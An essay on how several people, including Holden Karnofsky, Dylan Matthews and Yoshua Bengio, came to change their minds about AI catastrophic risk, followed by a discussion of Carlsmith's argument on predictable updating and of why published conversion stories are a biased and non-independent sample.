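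In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Holden Karnofsky asks how much he was to blame for taking so long to change his mind. He lists some bad reasons he might have had, such as stubbornness, a wish to avoid low-status people, or a failure to understand the argument, but he doesn't think any of them fits. He thinks new observations gradually changed his mind, and he isn't certain he was right to change it.

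His record mostly supports this explanation. He stated his main reason publicly, looked for evidence on it, and changed his mind when that reason failed. Someone determined to keep a conclusion would more likely have found another reason for it. Still, he had built GiveWell around measurable results, so he had something to lose if projects whose results nobody could measure turned out to be better. He gave up part of his preference for measurable work after reading about people who had done a great deal of good mainly by reasoning. One was the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who opposed slavery and the punishment of homosexuality. However, people remember Bentham partly because he was right, and they have forgotten many other confident reasoners of his time.

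Friends may also have influenced Karnofsky. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute, and he calls his changing social circle a minor factor. His financial interest in Anthropic cannot explain the reversal, because the company did not exist until 2021.

### Dylan Matthews and the missing institutions

In 2015 the American journalist Dylan Matthews went to a conference on effective altruism. He knew the movement mainly through people who took well-paid jobs to give money to global health charities. The main panel, with Bostrom, Russell, Nate Soares and Elon Musk, was about AI takeover, and most of the people he talked to were preoccupied with it too. He wrote in Vox that he feared speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting a movement that could do enormous good for poor people and animals.

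Matthews has since withdrawn this criticism. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he writes that it is "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". He blames two rules of thumb. One was the assumption that mainstream institutions would have reacted to anything so important. He expected computer scientists to issue joint warnings, as climate scientists do, and banks and insurers to prepare for the shock. When they didn't, he took it as a sign that there was little to worry about. He now thinks such institutions are worse at prediction than he had supposed, or less interested in it. Karnofsky had publicly described making a similar mistake ten years earlier.

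His other rule was to distrust anything that sounded like futurism. He thought of himself as a grumpy empiricist. He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but he thought an AI that could outwit people required too many leaps of imagination. He still thinks such speculation often fails, but it worked much better in this case than he expected.

He doesn't mention a motive for his original view, and there is no obvious one. He cared about the causes he thought were losing out, but he had no career in another cause to protect. He has more reason to be biased now, because he has left journalism and works for Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He also calls himself deeply averse to conflict and says the angry response to his article made him sad, but his friends' disapproval was not enough to change his view at the time.

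He thinks his error was to dismiss the possibility that AI would improve quickly and matter enormously. That concession is narrower than his title might suggest, since he does not say he should have adopted anyone's estimate of the danger in 2015. Some of the people he met there, including Amanda Askell and Buck Shlegeris, had not yet switched to AI safety full time.

He has also come to trust the people who predicted this. At the end of 2024 Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, two forecasters from that community, made predictions about AI in 2025, and Matthews found them very accurate, though they underestimated the companies' revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and Matthews reports that companies were on course to invest $650–700 billion. These forecasts could have been wrong, so their success is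 evidence. But Matthews chose these forecasters after he knew how they had done, which makes the community's record look better than it would if he had counted everybody's predictions. He admits that trusting a whole group is a crude rule, and that the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, got some things badly wrong.

### Yoshua Bengio and the argument he already knew

Yoshua Bengio helped develop the methods behind modern AI, including the work on "attention" that led to today's language models. In May 2023 the BBC reported that he felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio says he never said this, and he wrote his own explanation in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. In it, he comes closer than Karnofsky or Matthews to blaming a motive for his delay in accepting the case.

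He read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible* in 2019 and understood the argument that people might lose control of AI, but it didn't change his work. He thought that human-level AI was decades to centuries away, that society would benefit greatly long before then, and that nobody could design safety measures for machines unlike any that existed. He was glad that other people studied safety, while he worked on ethical guidelines and on medical and environmental uses of AI, "somehow looking the other way" from catastrophe, in his words.

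When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he looked for failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language had impressed him. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning. He had also spent more than two years on a method that he thought might supply what language models still lacked. He cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, gave him a reason to expect superhuman AI soon afterwards. Computers can share what they have learned far faster than people, whose speech carries only about 39 bits a second.

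Bengio signed an open letter calling for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, and began reading about AI safety. He concluded that nobody yet knew how to make AI agents controllable. Since then he has campaigned for regulation and founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI.

He says the change was hard because it called into question the value of his career and his view of himself as someone doing good. He thinks people in this position tend to brush the thought aside or look for reassuring arguments, and some days he still wishes he could do the same. His love for his young grandson makes the danger harder to ignore. He thinks psychological biases probably affect his present opinions too, and asks people on both sides to examine why they feel so certain.

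He changed his estimate of the timing in response to evidence, but that does not fully explain why Russell's argument had so little effect on him in 2019. His earlier estimate, "decades to centuries", included the possibility of thirty years, which may be too little time if safety research is slow. ChatGPT also gave him little evidence about whether advanced systems would share human values. But if his career had been the main obstacle, it is odd that he changed his mind within a few months, when he had as much to lose as before. The most likely explanation is that both the evidence and his career mattered. He could avoid a painful question without believing anything unreasonable while the danger seemed remote, but not after the new models made it seem closer.

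### A specialist who could not decide

A data scientist in Finland spent four years on the question without reaching an answer. She had a master's degree in computer science, worked with language software, and joined her university's effective altruism group in 2018. She saw AI as programming and statistics, and her professors had taught her that its real dangers were biased data, military use and lost jobs. When people in the group mentioned extinction, she assumed they did not know how the technology worked.

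She later recognised several ways she had avoided forming an opinion. After giving up on *Superintelligence* partway through, she announced that she would worry about people misusing AI instead, but did nothing about that either. She said she could not judge the subject because she had not read enough, and then put off reading. When it occurred to her that she might be suited to safety work, she decided she wasn't talented enough. An 80,000 Hours podcast seemed to confirm that the work required a doctorate from a particular group at a top university. Another student heard the same passage and concluded that a motivated person didn't need a doctorate.

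She also told herself that her friends used "AI" to mean something different from what she built at work. She could no longer believe this when she saw an advertisement for a safety training course that taught the skills she used every day. She considered worrying about engineered viruses instead, until she noticed that she found disasters likely only in fields she knew nothing about.

By then her hesitation had affected other people. One member of the group told her they took the danger less seriously because she knew about AI and didn't seem worried. Her friends had mistaken her silence for an informed judgement, which she didn't have. This is a small example of what Karnofsky found about experts.

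In 2021 she finished *Superintelligence* and took the danger less seriously than before, because she was put off by passages such as Bostrom's suggestion that a machine might borrow its values from superintelligences built by aliens in other universes. She liked *Human Compatible* much better, but still thought the problem was far from anything she could work on. She then took a course on AI safety, and noticed that after each discussion she felt relieved that nobody had realized she was only pretending to fit in. What she learned changed the opinions of the person she was pretending to be, but not her own.

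She had a strong motive to accept the case. She already had the right skills, there was money for projects, and she admired people in the field. She also loved the movement, and thought she might have to leave it if she decided it was wrong about its leading cause. She wished she could press a button and be convinced. She asked her friends whether they would still want her around if she gave up on the question, and they said yes. When she wrote about this in 2022, she still had no settled view, though she thought safe AI would be harder to build than powerful AI and doubted that current methods would lead to AGI.

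Anyone who knew only her incentives would have expected her to join the believers. But her work made the case harder to accept, because accepting it meant thinking that nearly everyone who had taught her about AI was mistaken. These pressures may help explain why she put off deciding, but they aren't evidence for either answer. She also had trouble with the arguments themselves, because people kept sending her links instead of explaining what had convinced them. When she finally asked her friends, most said they had found AI important before they read anything.

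### Sorting doubts into two lists

Another effective altruist, who had been interested in machine learning before he joined the movement, mostly accepted the case but kept hesitating. He wrote down his hesitations and asked whether each one should affect his credence. The table lists most of them.

| He thought it should not affect his credence | He thought it might |
|---|---|
| He enjoyed arguing against accepted views | Predictions about technology are often badly wrong |
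| He wanted children and hated to think that AI might kill them | Many intelligent people disagree |
| He had joined the movement to save lives now, and wanted it to stay varied | The long-term future may be worth less than people hope |
| He found Yudkowsky's writing overblown | Yudkowsky had been overconfident about dates before |
| He disliked embarrassment, and a prophet of doom can never enjoy being right | The story resembles those that religions tell |

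He also found that his suspicions would have let him discount anyone who was alarmed about AI. He thought it too convenient that AI experts saw the problem they enjoyed as the most important one, and he thought other people who worried didn't know enough. He decided that neither suspicion deserved much weight, since both experts and non-experts were worried. A reader pointed out that AI may be fun for both groups, so they could still share a bias.

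The exercise left him more confident that AI was the largest existential risk by a wide margin. It helps separate reasons from causes, but he had nearly made up his mind before he started, which may have made it easier to dismiss a doubt as merely personal. He also sorted only his reasons for hesitating, and a fairer exercise would apply the same test to his reasons for believing, including his early interest in machine learning and his respect for the people who agreed with him.

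### Why expected worry should count now

Many people grew more worried when AI improved, even if they had expected the improvement. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, argues that this is often a mistake, because someone who expects to be more worried later, and trusts that later judgement, should be more worried now.

The reason is that a consistent person's present credence equals the average of the credences she might hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely she is to see it. Carlsmith gives an example with GPT-6, which in 2023 was an imaginary future model. Suppose a woman thinks it is 80 per cent likely to be "scary smart". She would put the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent if it was and 10 per cent if it was not. Her credence today should be

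0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

But the model is only an idea to her, so she may say that she would be at 20 per cent if it was scary smart, which gives 18 per cent overall. If the model then turns out as clever as she expected and frightens her into saying 50 per cent, she has not learned anything surprising. Her earlier figure left out a reaction she could have foreseen.

She may still be able to predict which way her credence will move. Suppose a woman in a boat thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10 per cent chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill her. Her chance of dying is 8 per cent. A mile downstream, she will see a sign only if there is no waterfall. There is an 80 per cent chance that she will see no sign and her estimate will rise to 10 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance that it will fall to zero, so the average is still 8 per cent. Similarly,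 someone who expects AGI but thinks it will probably be safe should expect to become a little more worried as it approaches.

Under this rule, the chance that her credence in disaster will ever grow tenfold is at most one in ten. If she were at 1 per cent and thought she had a 20 per cent chance of later reaching 10 per cent, that possibility alone would contribute 0.2 × 10% = 2% to her present credence, contradicting the 1 per cent she started with. The same limit applies to people who are almost certain of disaster and expect to find some hope later.

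Carlsmith thinks he broke the rule himself. He first heard about AI risk at a picnic in 2013, and laughed. In 2021 he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5 per cent, and the chance that people would build the relevant systems by then at 65 per cent. This implied that if the systems existed, he would be about 92 per cent sure of avoiding catastrophe. When he imagined facing such machines, he realised he would be far more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate of the risk. New chatbots also alarmed him, even though he had expected AI to improve quickly. He thinks people in this position should admit the mistake and move straight to their best estimate, rather than change slowly to look consistent.

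By this standard, Bengio's change may have been reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 2019 he saw a 5 per cent chance of machines mastering language by 2023, and put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent if they did and 2 per cent if they did not. His overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe should then have been 2.9 per cent in 2019, and raising it to 20 per cent after machines mastered language would have been a proper response to a surprise.

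Expecting to be more afraid later is a reason to be more afraid now only if the later fear will come from knowing more. A woman who is afraid of flying knows that she will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane, but she should ignore this when she books her ticket. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self, who will have seen more. But a powerful model can be frightening simply because it is impressive. A donor who expects the next model to alarm her should ask what she would have learned about its aims, or about her ability to reduce the danger.

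### The limits of conversion stories

People who write about changing their minds don't represent everyone who does. Suppose 100 altruists come to accept the case and another 100 come to reject it. If 20 of those who accept it publish an account, because their new colleagues want to read it, and only 2 of those who reject it do, a reader will find ten accounts of accepting the case for every one of rejecting it. The mathematician who gave up the idea of a career in AI safety is a rare example of someone who wrote about moving in the other direction. People who looked at the argument once, found it weak and went back to work have even less reason to write.

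These stories are also connected. Russell influenced both Karnofsky and Bengio, and Matthews works for an organisation that Karnofsky helped to found. Their changes of mind should therefore count for less than if each had reached the conclusion independently.

Faulty memory can also make these accounts less reliable. Karnofsky recalls going to the Singularity Summit in 2011, but he links to his June 2010 post, which says he planned to attend that year's summit. He may have gone to both, or he may have the year wrong. The date hardly matters, but his motives at the time are harder to check. Matthews says that in 2015 he might not have been able to put his bias against futurism into words, so he is partly reconstructing what he thought. Hindsight makes this worse, because an objection that has since failed tends to look as if it had never been reasonable. The best protection is a record from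 the time, such as the GiveWell post.

Even an accurate account of Matthews's mistake about AI progress supports only part of the case. The rapid improvement since 2015 supports the premise about timing, which he had dismissed, but it doesn't show whether advanced systems will have dangerous aims or whether donors can do anything about them.

Readers of his essay argued about this last point. One accepted that the community had been right about progress, but could not name a breakthrough that had made AI safer, and thought companies would have studied how their models work anyway because customers want reliable products. Others answered that effective altruists had helped to staff government institutes and independent testing groups, often for less pay than they could have earned elsewhere. Another suggested that early warnings about AI might have done harm by drawing in the founders of leading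 companies and starting the race sooner. Even if Matthews is right about his error in 2015, that does not settle which of these readers is correct.
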